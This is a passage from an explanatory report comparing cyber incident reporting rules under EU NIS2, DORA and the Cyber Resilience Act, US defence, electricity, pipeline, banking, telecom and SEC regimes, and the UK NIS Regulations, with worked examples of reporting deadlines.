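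National authorities can reduce the uncertainty by publishing their own thresholds, but these may differ between countries, as they did under NIS1. The remaining differences are smaller because NIS2 has made the deadlines and most of the list of covered entities uniform, but they still matter to a company that runs hospitals in five countries and has to check five sets of guidance during an attack.

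### Separate rules for finance and for manufacturers

Where another EU law imposes equivalent duties on a particular sector, that law applies instead of NIS2. The main example is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms report to their financial regulator, and the NIS2 authorities must have immediate access to the reports.

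DORA has a formal classification step. A financial firm must first decide whether an incident is "major", which requires that it affects a critical service. It must also either involve a malicious break-in that could lead to data loss or pass at least two of a set of thresholds. These include:

- more than 10 per cent of the service's clients affected, or more than 100,000
- more than two hours' downtime for a critical function, or an incident lasting more than 24 hours
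- costs and losses above €100,000
- effects in at least two member states.

A firm must submit its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Suppose a bank learns at 09:00 that its payment app has failed, and the failure lasts three hours and affects 12 per cent of the app's clients, which passes two thresholds. If the bank classifies the incident as major at 13:00, the report is due at 17:00. If it does so at 07:00 the next morning, it has only two hours to report, because the 24-hour limit expires at 09:00. But a firm that realises only on the third day that an incident is major has four hours from that point.

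The four-hour deadline is therefore less strict than it sounds, because it runs from the firm's own decision. But the thresholds are low for a large bank, which could easily spend €100,000 dealing with an incident.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that make digital products, from home routers to industrial control software. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, while most of its other requirements start in December 2027. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect the security of those products. They report to a national CSIRT and ENISA at the same time.

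A manufacturer may therefore have to report even if nobody has attacked its own systems. If criminals use a flaw in a pump controller to break into a water utility, the utility reports the incident under NIS2, and the controller's manufacturer reports the flaw once it has reliable evidence of the attack. The duty to report severe incidents covers attacks on the manufacturer itself, such as the SolarWinds compromise.

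| | NIS2 | DORA | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, and some small ones | Financial firms | Manufacturers of digital products |
| What starts the first deadline | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Classifying an incident as major | Becoming aware of an exploited flaw or severe incident |
| First report | 24 hours | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours |
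| Second report | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | One month after the second | One month after the latest intermediate report | 14 days after a remedy is available for a flaw, or one month after the second report for an incident |

DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act are regulations, so they bind companies directly in every member state. NIS2 binds companies only once their government has transposed it into national law, and many governments were late.

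### How many states have transposed NIS2

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to transpose the NIS2 Directive into national law. Six weeks later, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to transpose it fully, according to the European Commission's *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024). By March 2026, France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain had still not done so. Of these, only Spain had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026).

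In July 2026 the Commission took all of these except Luxembourg to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for a lump sum and daily penalties. According to The Record, states rarely pay such fines, because they usually pass the law while the case is under way.

The Netherlands did so within weeks. Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August* put the number of organisations affected at around 8,000. More than half had not registered with the authorities when registration became mandatory, Monterie (2026) reported in *Helft NIS2-organisaties mist deadline*.

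France's National Assembly approved its bill on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64, but deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text, according to LCP. The Irish cabinet has approved publication of a bill, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026). In July, the Irish government expected to complete transposition by the end of the year.

That suggests 24 of the 27 states had transposed NIS2 by late November 2026. The count assumes that Luxembourg was left out of the court case because it had finished transposing the directive, and that Spain has not passed a law since July. In the remaining three countries, most of the organisations that NIS2 is meant to cover have no duty under it to report. In France, the 500 or so entities already covered have obligations under older rules, but the other 15,000 or more will be covered only under the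 new law.

### The January 2026 amendments

On 20 January 2026, while several states were still working on the original directive, the Commission proposed to amend it. The main change to reporting concerns ransomware. According to *EU cybersecurity package*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, future Commission rules on incident reports would have to require an operator to state whether it had detected a ransomware attack, how the attackers got in and what it had done to limit the damage.

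After a significant incident, authorities could also ask about any ransom demand. The operator would have to say whether it had received one, from whom, and whether it had paid. If it had paid, it would also have to give the amount, the means of payment and the recipient, including any cryptocurrency wallet.

This duty is weaker than CIRCIA's, which would apply to every ransom payment whether or not the agency asked. Under the EU proposal, an authority that did not ask might never learn about a payment. A company that paid criminals before they caused a significant incident would not have to disclose the payment. The proposal would produce better information about individual cases, but not a complete count of ransom payments unless authorities asked every time.

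The proposal would also create a class of "small mid-cap" companies, with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. About 22,500 companies would face lighter supervision, mostly because they would move from the essential class to the important one, but they would still have to report incidents.

Another change would stop member states from adding to the Commission's technical security requirements for a sector once the Commission has set them. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes this change as covering security measures, so it would not by itself give hospitals and railways a common reporting threshold.

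The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the amendments. Member states would then have 12 months to write them into national law. Inside Privacy expected negotiations later in 2026, and The Record still described the changes as proposals in July. Even if the EU adopted the text by the end of 2026, national laws would not need to include the ransomware questions until late 2027.

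## What must US defence contractors report?

In November 2013 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, made reporting cyber incidents a condition of doing business with it. Reporting under CIRCIA and NIS2 required legislation first, but the department could move faster because it was the customer.

A regulator needs statutory authority to impose a reporting duty, but a buyer can write one into its contracts, and suppliers that object can decline the work. The drawback is that the duty binds only companies in the supply chain. A power company with no defence work does not have to report to the Department of Defense under these rules, even if a nearby military base depends on its electricity. Enforcement also falls to contracting officers, who manage each contract, rather than to a cybersecurity regulator. Congress has separately imposed reporting duties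 on some contractors by statute.

The Department of Defense mainly wanted to protect its own information on contractors' computers. The original rule in the Federal Register (2013) therefore covered only controlled technical information, which is restricted technical data with a military or space use. The department widened the rule in 2015, and the final version in the Federal Register (2016) covered every category of "controlled unclassified information" (CUI), the government's term for information that is sensitive but not secret.

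### What counts as an incident

The current reporting requirement is in *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), clause 252.204-7012 of the Department of Defense's procurement rules. The clause goes into every defence contract except those solely for off-the-shelf products.

The clause protects "covered defense information". This is controlled technical information or other CUI that the department supplies and identifies in the contract, or that the contractor collects, creates or uses while doing the work. Engineering drawings, test reports and source code can qualify. Companies can find it hard to tell which of their information is CUI, and have complained to the Pentagon that officials mark it inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

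A cyber incident is any action taken through computer networks that compromises a system or its information, or has an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on either. "Compromise" includes cases where someone may have copied or disclosed information without permission. The definition sets no minimum severity, so its threshold is lower than those of CIRCIA and NIS2.

The clause requires a contractor to report an incident only if it affects a system that handles covered defense information, the information on that system, or the contractor's ability to provide "operationally critical support". A contractor must therefore report a single piece of malware on a server that holds missile drawings, but may not have to report an attack that destroys a separate payroll network.

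### From discovery to damage assessment

Suppose a small machine shop makes aircraft parts from restricted drawings. At 09:00 on Monday 1 June, its IT manager finds malware on the server that holds them. The shop has 72 hours from discovery, until 09:00 on Thursday, to report through DIBNet, the Department of Defense's portal. Reporting requires a department-approved digital certificate, so a company that applies for one only after an attack will lose part of its 72 hours.

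The contractor must also look for evidence that the intruder reached covered defense information. It must identify the affected computers, data and user accounts, and check other systems on its network that the intruder may have entered. If staff isolate the malware, they must send it to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which also handles the reports.

The shop must keep images (complete copies) of every system it knows to be affected, along with relevant records of network traffic. It must keep them for at least 90 days after reporting (until 2 September if it reported on 4 June), which gives the department time to request or decline the images. CISA's proposed rule would require two years.

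If the Defense Department wants to investigate further, the contractor must provide any additional information or equipment needed for forensic analysis. If the department decides to assess the damage, the contractor must hand over the system images and traffic records it kept. Investigators can then check the contractor's account against the evidence.

The reporting duty can also apply to subcontractors that have never dealt with the Pentagon directly, such as a machine shop. A prime contractor must include the clause, unaltered, in any subcontract that involves covered defense information or operationally critical support, and each subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. A subcontractor reports directly to the Pentagon and gives the company above it only the report number. A contractor that stores covered defense information with an outside cloud provider must ensure that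 the provider complies with the same duties on reporting, malware, preservation and access.

The department must protect trade secrets and details that identify the contractor. But the clause treats a report as information created for the department, which can use it for any lawful government purpose, subject to other legal limits. The department can also pass reports to law enforcement.

### Has the procurement overhaul changed the clause?

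The Trump administration's rewrite of federal procurement rules has not changed the clause's number or its May 2024 text. Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers have followed the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, which puts the accompanying policy in a new section, 240.370. The older policy formally remains in subpart 204.73, but contracting officers no longer apply it.

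Under section 240.370, a contracting officer must not treat a reported incident, by itself, as evidence of inadequate security. The officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging whether the contractor complied, and must consider the incident as part of an overall assessment. Contractors are not immune if the investigation finds that they neglected their defences.

### Separate duties for critical and cleared contractors

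GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, lists three federal regulations with incident reporting requirements for the defence industry. Together with the voluntary programme, they create four routes for a report:

| Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors with covered defense information | Incidents affecting the information or the systems that handle it | 72 hours from discovery | DC3 |
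| Contractors providing operationally critical support | Incidents affecting their ability to provide it | 72 hours from discovery | DC3 |
| Contractors cleared to handle classified information | Actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage, including on unclassified systems | "Promptly" | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Defence companies reporting voluntarily | Activity that does not meet the mandatory test | None | DC3 |

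The duty on operationally critical contractors most closely resembles ordinary critical infrastructure reporting because it concerns whether a service still works. It covers air, sea and land transport and other logistics that the armed forces need to deploy, if the contract designates them as critical. If ransomware stops a shipping company from loading military cargo, the company must report it even if the attackers steal nothing.

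A cleared shipbuilder that finds a foreign spy in its unclassified design network would probably have to file two reports, one to DC3 and one to the counterintelligence agency.

Defence companies have filed far more voluntary reports than mandatory ones. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) counted 4,371 voluntary reports from 2015 to 2021 and just over 1,500 mandatory ones, which began in September 2015. This is some evidence that companies will share a lot even when the law doesn't compel them. But defence companies have an unusually strong reason to cooperate with their main customer, and the voluntary reports concern activity below the mandatory threshold, which is presumably less embarrassing to admit.

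### What GAO found in the mandatory reports

GAO's 2022 audit provides unusually direct evidence of how companies comply with a 72-hour rule. GAO drew a random sample of mandatory reports from 2015 to 2021, large enough to estimate results for all of them, generally to within 8 percentage points. It also held two discussion groups with defence companies. The audit's most widely quoted figure, 12,000 incidents since 2015, covers the Defense Department's own networks rather than contractors'.

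An estimated 51 per cent of the reports arrived more than four days after discovery, and 20 per cent more than 20 days after. GAO used a four-day cutoff because the records did not give the hour of discovery, so the true share that missed the 72-hour deadline may be higher.

Many reports also lacked basic facts:

| Question | Clear answer | Unknown, unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attack succeed? | 45% | 55% |
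| Did it affect covered defense information? | 79% | 21% |
| Which defence programmes did it involve, if any? | 80% | 20% |
| Which contract or government contact did it concern? | 87% | 13% |

DC3 officials said it was unrealistic to expect all the required information within three days. The companies agreed that three days was reasonable for a first report but said they knew little by then. Later reports could have filled the gaps, but only about 11 per cent of reports had a follow-up. DC3's analysts asked companies for more information, which took considerable effort, and they sometimes got no reply.

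The wording of the clause was part of the problem. Some companies counted "discovery" from the end of an internal review that confirmed the incident, which delayed their reports by several weeks. If they also reported that later date, GAO's figures understate how long the department waited after company staff first noticed something wrong.

The SolarWinds attack exposed a disagreement over what counts as an incident. Several defence companies found the malicious code on their systems but did not report it because they had not seen it run or any data leave. That is a doubtful reading of "potentially adverse effect", since the code gave intruders a hidden way in. Because these companies interpreted a low reporting threshold as a higher one, the department did not receive reports that would have helped it judge how far the attack had spread.

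DC3 also could not enforce the deadline, which was up to each contract's contracting officer to enforce. DC3's officials generally preferred complete reports to fast ones, except when an attack threatened a contractor's ability to support the military. Companies therefore had little reason to fear that DC3 would penalise them for reporting late.

The audit also found that the department's own cybersecurity teams monitored contractors' connections to the military network but did not pass the incidents they found there to DC3.

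By September 2025, GAO had closed four of its six recommendations as implemented, including the two about contractors. DC3 now briefs other military and law enforcement bodies twice a week on mandatory reports. Since May 2023 the department has also briefed companies on why reporting matters, and it offers some of them free security services.

When GAO closed the recommendation on late and incomplete reports, it cited these activities, not any improvement in the reports. The May 2024 clause still does not define "discovery", although the department's own officials had identified the lack of a definition as one cause of the problem. Without a repeat of the audit, nobody can say whether companies now report sooner.

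### The eight-hour rule for all federal contractors

DoD, GSA, and NASA's *Cyber Threat and Incident Reporting and Information Sharing* (October 2023) proposed extending incident reporting to contractors across the federal government. Contractors that supply or use information technology in their federal work would have had to tell CISA within eight hours of discovering that an incident might have occurred, then send updates every 72 hours until they had dealt with it.

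The agencies do not appear to have published the final rule yet. The government's regulatory agenda placed it in the final stage with a target of September 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army’s Janus Program* (2026).

A separate rule on CUI is easy to confuse with this one, partly because its first version also had an eight-hour deadline. According to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), a revised proposal of 23 June 2026 would give companies working for civilian agencies duties that defence contractors have long had. Civilian contractors would report to CISA, while defence contractors would continue to use DIBNet.

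The revised CUI rule gives contractors 72 hours from discovery to report an incident, instead of the eight hours that companies had objected to. Ward & Berry's *The FAR Overhaul’s CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking* notes that the new deadline matches both the defence clause and CIRCIA. In early October, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) reported that the CUI rules were close to completion. The government would find it awkward to keep the eight-hour deadline in the broader rule after dropping it from the CUI rule, but it has not said what it will do.

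### Certification and the risk of a fraud case

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme affects what a company risks by filing an incident report, though it does not itself require such reports. It requires a company to show that it meets a set level of security to win certain defence contracts. At the lower levels, the company may assess itself, and one of its senior officials must affirm each year that it still complies.

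Independent assessors were due to check many more companies from 10 November 2026. The department suspended that phase on 13 July and told contracting officers to remove the requirement from existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Small companies had complained about the cost. For now the department relies on self-assessments and some evaluations by its own staff. In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had since outlined possible reforms.

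Self-assessment leaves room for error and exaggeration. Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubted their own scores even as the scores reached a record high.

A contractor that reports an inflated score can be sued for fraud under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Employees can also bring a case and keep part of the proceeds. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. It had given itself a security score of 104 out of 110, and did not correct it for almost a year after a consultant calculated the true figure as minus 142. It had also used an outside email provider without ensuring that the provider met the clause's requirements, including those on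 incident reporting.

A company that has overstated its security therefore has a strong reason not to report an attack. Its report could lead investigators to the systems whose defences it misdescribed, and the policy in section 240.370 would not protect it from what they found. But failing to report breaches the contract, and any employee who knows about the attack could become a whistleblower. That risk gives a company with accurate scores a good reason to report, while the choice for a company with inflated scores may depend on how many people know about the attack.

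Independent assessments would ease this conflict by exposing inflated scores before an attack, when correcting them costs less. The department has saved small companies considerable expense by suspending the assessments, but it has also left more of them with inflated scores to hide when they decide whether to report an attack.

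## What do US power, pipeline, banking and telecom rules require?

While CIRCIA is unfinished, power companies, pipelines, banks and phone companies report incidents under their own industries' rules. The deadlines are hard to compare because they run from different points. A bank has 36 hours from when it decides an incident is serious, while most phone companies have two hours from when they discover an outage.

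| Rule | Who receives the report | Clock trigger | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: CIP-008 | The industry's information-sharing centre and CISA | The utility determines that an incident or attempt qualifies | One hour for an incident, the end of the next day for an attempt |
| Electricity: DOE-417 | Department of Energy | Usually the incident itself | One hour, six hours or the end of the next day |
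| Pipelines: TSA directives | CISA | The operator identifies an incident | 24 hours |
| Banks: 36-hour rule | The bank's main federal regulator | The bank determines that the incident qualifies | 36 hours |
| Telecoms: outages | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | The company discovers the outage | Two hours for most phone companies |
| Telecoms: data breaches (2023 version) | FCC, FBI and Secret Service | The company reasonably determines that a breach has occurred | Seven business days |
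| Listed companies: Form 8-K | The public | The company determines that the incident is material | Four business days |

### Electricity: from no reports to a handful

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, writes the security standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can enforce them. CIP-008, the incident reporting standard, requires utilities to report to CISA and to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC runs.

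Until 2021, utilities had to report an incident only if it had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", meaning the jobs that keep the grid stable. They did not have to report an intruder who got through a control centre's firewall but had not yet interfered with anything. According to FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), also known as Order 848, there were no reportable incidents in 2015 or 2016.

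FERC concluded that the threshold might be hiding the true scale of the threat, and NERC had already recommended counting harmless incidents that could lead to serious ones. FERC therefore told NERC to require reports of attempted as well as successful attacks. The new requirement would cover the electronic perimeter around important control systems, along with the firewalls, login servers and alarms that guard it. Each report would have to give the attack's effect on operations, the method used and how far the attacker got or tried to get.

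NERC and some other commenters wanted to collect the information through a standing data request, which would be easier to change than a standard. FERC preferred a binding standard because it could approve, audit and enforce one. It also thought the extra burden was reasonable, since utilities already had to log failed logins. That argument understates the work, because software can log a failed login automatically, but someone has to decide whether it was an attack or an engineer mistyping a password.

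The new version, CIP-008-6, took effect on 1 January 2021. Once a utility determines that a compromise has occurred, it must report it within one hour. If it determines that someone attempted a compromise, it has until the end of the next day.

The change produced very few reports. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) counts two in 2021, eight in 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2024. All 16 were attempts, so utilities reported no incidents in those four years that met the higher test of actual compromise. In 2025 the E-ISAC received one report, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026).

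The three reports from 2024 describe fairly ordinary events:

- One utility received 20 alerts about failed logins from addresses in Wyoming and Florida that used the same username.
- Another faced two waves of login attempts on its remote-access system about a month apart. The second locked about 20 accounts and strained the IT help desk.
- A third found a foreign address scanning its control network, which the firewall then blocked.

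The US grid probably experienced more than three such events in a year, since organisations with remote-access systems see failed logins and scans all the time. The low count is more likely to be the result of utilities applying very different tests. CIP-008-6 requires each utility to write its own criteria for what counts as an attempt, so a utility that defines an attempt narrowly can report nothing and still comply fully.

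Some in the industry dispute that the number should be higher. In comments published by NERC (2022), one group warned against over-reporting and pointed out that many of the protected systems do not face the internet. This is a fair reason not to expect thousands of reports, but it is less convincing for the remote-access gateways that guard those systems, because the gateways often do face the internet. Control Global's *NERC Cyber Security Incident Reporting Is Obscuring the Truth* criticizes NERC more harshly, accusing it of avoiding the word "cyber" even when it publishes lessons from cyber-related cases.

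NERC has been working since 2022 on a minimum standard for what counts as an attempt. Its drafters were still discussing how to determine this in May 2025, according to NERC's *Meeting Notes* (2025). That September, NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* (2025) said the project was not a high priority for the time being. Eleven revised security standards will take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), but NERC wrote them to accommodate virtualisation (running several simulated computers on one machine), not to define an attempt.

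### The Energy Department's form

Utilities must also report to the Department of Energy on a form called DOE-417, which covers storms, physical attacks and equipment failures as well as cyber incidents. The Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* sets these deadlines for cyber events:

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An incident that meets NERC's test of actual compromise | One hour after the incident |
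| Any other cyber event that interrupts the electrical system | One hour after the incident |
| A cyber event that could affect the system's adequacy or reliability | Six hours after the incident |
| An attempt to compromise an important grid control system or its defences | The end of the next calendar day after the utility determines that there was an attempt |

The form covers more than CIP-008 because it applies to electric utilities generally. If malware cut power to the customers of a small local utility that ran no part of the high-voltage grid, CIP-008 might not apply, but the utility would still have to report to the department within an hour.

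The deadline is harder to interpret. If "within one hour of the incident" is counted from the attack itself, a utility that discovers an intruder after a week has already missed it. The department's documents also give two deadlines for the final report, 72 hours after the incident in one place and 72 hours after detection in another. During an emergency, a utility can telephone first and send the form later.

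One form can satisfy both rules. If the utility ticks the right boxes, the Department of Energy emails the form to the E-ISAC and CISA, and the utility has met its CIP-008 duty. But the department's *Form DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* warns that the agency is not responsible for making sure the emails arrive, so a careful utility will confirm that they did.

### Pipelines: emergency orders that keep being renewed

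The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates pipeline security as well as airport screening. On 27 May 2021, 20 days after Colonial Pipeline discovered the ransomware attack on its systems, TSA ordered critical pipeline operators to report incidents to CISA. It used an emergency power that lets it issue security directives without consulting the public first.

The original deadline was 12 hours. A year later, TSA extended it to 24 hours and made no other substantive change, according to its Federal Register notice. Railways already had 24 hours under separate directives.

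TSA decides which pipelines are critical, based on factors such as the volume they carry and the other critical sectors they serve, and notifies their owners. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024) requires those owners to report:

- unauthorised access to an office or industrial control system
- malicious software on either kind of system
- an attack that denies service to any system
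- a physical attack on the company's network, such as cutting communication lines
- any other cyber incident that disrupts operations, or could disrupt the safe and efficient flow of fuel.

This threshold is much lower than CIRCIA's would be. An operator must report malware on a single office computer even if it does no damage. Unauthorised access can include an employee using a shared password against company policy.

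The 24 hours start when the operator identifies an incident, which TSA defines to include an event that is still under investigation and may turn out to be harmless. The operator therefore cannot wait for its forensic team to establish the cause before starting the count. Some defence contractors did wait, counting "discovery" from the end of an internal review. TSA's wording leaves less room for this, but an operator can still dispute when an odd reading on a screen became a possible incident.

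If the operator lacks some of the required information, it must send what it has and supply the rest within 24 hours of obtaining it. TSA and CISA share the reports with each other, so the operator does not have to report separately to TSA. TSA treats the reports as sensitive security information, which restricts their disclosure.

The 2024 version of the directive was due to expire on 29 May 2025. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* still listed incident reporting among the requirements of TSA's pipeline and rail directives. An emergency order that TSA has to renew every year is an awkward basis for a permanent duty. Operators also had no formal chance to comment before the first one took effect.

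In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule through the normal rulemaking process. It would require about 293 operators to report incidents to CISA within 24 hours of identifying them: 115 pipelines, 73 freight railways, 34 passenger railways and transit agencies, and 71 bus companies. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years, but that includes security programmes for the higher-risk pipelines and railways as well as reporting. The comment period closed in February 2025, and TSA had not issued a final rule by June 2026.

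### Banking: two definitions and 36 hours

The three federal regulators that share supervision of US banks (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) adopted a joint reporting rule in November 2021. Banks have had to comply since May 2022. In June 2026, GAO still counted all three agencies' versions as established regulations.

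The rule sorts incidents in two steps. A "computer-security incident" is an event that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. The bank does not have to report one unless it is also a "notification incident", meaning that it has materially disrupted or degraded, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt or degrade, at least one of the following:

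- the bank's ability to carry out its operations or serve a material portion of its customers
- a business line whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or franchise value
- operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States.

Suppose a regional bank has 400,000 customers, of whom 300,000 use its app and website. At 18:00 on a Friday, a faulty software upgrade takes both offline. The outage already counts as a computer-security incident under the rule because the systems are unavailable, even though no attacker caused it.

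At 18:30 the engineers expect to reverse the upgrade within 20 minutes. The bank could reasonably decide that a short evening outage is not a material disruption. If service returned at 18:50, the bank would have had a computer-security incident but not a notification incident, so it would not have to notify its regulator.

Now suppose the reversal fails. At 22:00 three-quarters of the bank's customers still cannot reach their accounts online, and nobody knows when service will return. At 23:00 managers determine that the disruption is material. The 36 hours start then, rather than at the failure five hours earlier, and include the weekend. The bank must therefore notify its regulator as soon as possible and no later than 11:00 on Sunday.

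The two steps also separate disruption from theft. If a thief copied 300,000 customer records while every system kept working, confidentiality would be lost, but the bank might have no notification incident. It would probably still have to tell its regulator under older guidance on protecting customer information. A bank that found ransomware spreading towards its payment system, however, would have to report before any customer noticed, because a material disruption would be reasonably likely.

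Many banks rent their core systems from outside companies. Such a provider must tell each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, its services for four hours or more. The bank then decides for itself whether it must notify its regulator, and its 36 hours start from that decision.

A bank can notify its regulator by phone or email, and the rule prescribes no form and no follow-up report. The regulators expected only about 150 notices a year. Such a notice lets a supervisor learn quickly that a bank is in trouble, but it gives analysts little technical detail they could use to warn other banks. CIRCIA's much longer report would provide that detail, but banks would have to file a second report. Credit unions, which have their own regulator, must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing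 that a reportable incident has occurred.

### Telecoms: what happens when the phones keep working

The FCC has required phone companies to report major outages since the 1990s. Under the main threshold, a company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the number of minutes. An outage that cut off 40,000 users for 30 minutes would count, at 1.2 million user-minutes. If it lasted only 25 minutes, it would still reach 1 million user-minutes but would be too short to count. Outages that affect emergency calls have separate tests.

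Most phone companies must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, then send a fuller report within three days and a final one within 30 days. Internet phone services have 24 hours to send the first notice, or four hours if the outage affects emergency calls. These rules apply whether a cyberattack or a cut cable caused the outage. The FCC presumes the reports are confidential.

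Spies have good reason to keep a network running. In late 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into at least nine US telecom companies in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers took call records and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. This didn't have to interrupt any calls, so a company could suffer a serious espionage breach without having a reportable outage.

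The FCC's data breach rule covers some of that gap. Since 2007, carriers have had to tell the FBI and the Secret Service within seven business days about intentional breaches of customers' call and account records. In December 2023 the FCC voted to require that carriers notify it too, and to extend the rule to other personal data and accidental breaches. Carriers could report breaches affecting fewer than 500 customers in an annual summary if they were unlikely to cause harm. But even the expanded rule concerns customers' data, so an intruder who mapped a carrier's network without touching that data might not trigger it.

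Telecom trade associations challenged the expanded rule in court. They argued that the FCC had no authority over such a wide range of personal data, and that Congress had barred the rule by striking down the agency's broader privacy order in 2017. The law forbids an agency to reissue a rule in "substantially the same form" after Congress has rejected it. In August 2025 the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld the FCC's rule by two votes to one. The majority found that the breach rule was not substantially the same because it was only a small part of what Congress had rejected.

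The FCC had postponed the new notification duties until the White House budget office approved their paperwork, so the ruling did not by itself bring them into force.

Salt Typhoon also led the FCC to try to regulate security directly. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, it ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed making carriers certify each year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks. Together, these steps would have given the FCC grounds to question a carrier's defences before an attack, but neither created a new duty to report incidents.

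The FCC reversed itself on 20 November 2025, again by two votes to one. The majority said the earlier ruling had misread the 1994 law, and pointed to carriers' voluntary promises to repair flaws faster, tighten access and share more information. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that voluntary promises were no substitute for enforceable duties. The reversal left the outage and breach rules in place, so the FCC can still learn of phone outages and leaks of customer records. But it again depends largely on carriers' voluntary reports to learn of intrusions that cause neither.

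### The SEC rule, written for investors

The SEC's disclosure rule for investors covers listed companies in all of these industries. Since December 2023, they have had to describe any material cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the public notice companies file about important events. Smaller companies had until June 2024 to start.

The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. If a company finds an intruder on Monday 1 June and decides on Monday 8 June that the incident is material, the filing is due on Friday 12 June. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay".

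The filing must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material or likely effect on the business. Companies may leave out technical details that would hamper their response. The US Attorney General can delay a filing if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

Criminals can also exploit the public disclosure requirement. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. Some companies have instead filed under Item 1.05 too early, before deciding whether an incident was material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to use a different item in such cases so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

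Banking trade groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05, arguing that early publicity helps attackers and conflicts with confidential reporting to the government. The item was still in force at the end of 2025.

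## How do the UK, Switzerland and Australia run their regimes?

The UK's reporting rules come from the EU's first NIS directive, which it wrote into national law in 2018 as the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations and kept after leaving the EU. It had no obligation to adopt NIS2. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make many of the same changes as NIS2, but it was still before Parliament in early December 2026. Switzerland and Australia already have newer regimes in force.

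### The UK's continuity test

The UK's NIS Regulations apply to operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. Twelve regulators enforce the rules because the risks and technology differ between sectors, according to the UK Government's *Summary of the Bill*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, handles digital infrastructure, while Northern Ireland's Department of Finance handles most sectors there.

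In the UK, operators of essential services must report incidents that have a significant impact on the continuity of those services, a threshold kept from the 2016 directive. They must tell their regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of such an incident, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains. The cause does not matter, so a power cut or a staff mistake can count as well as an attack. The regulator passes the information to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is the national CSIRT and part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

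Regulators usually set the thresholds in guidance. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, give two examples. In England, a health incident qualifies if it causes any excess deaths or casualties, or puts more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. Digital service providers report to the Information Commissioner if an incident does any of the following:

- makes the service unavailable for more than 750,000 user-hours
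- compromises data affecting more than 15,000 UK users
- creates a risk to life, public safety or public security
- causes more than £850,000 of damage to at least one user.

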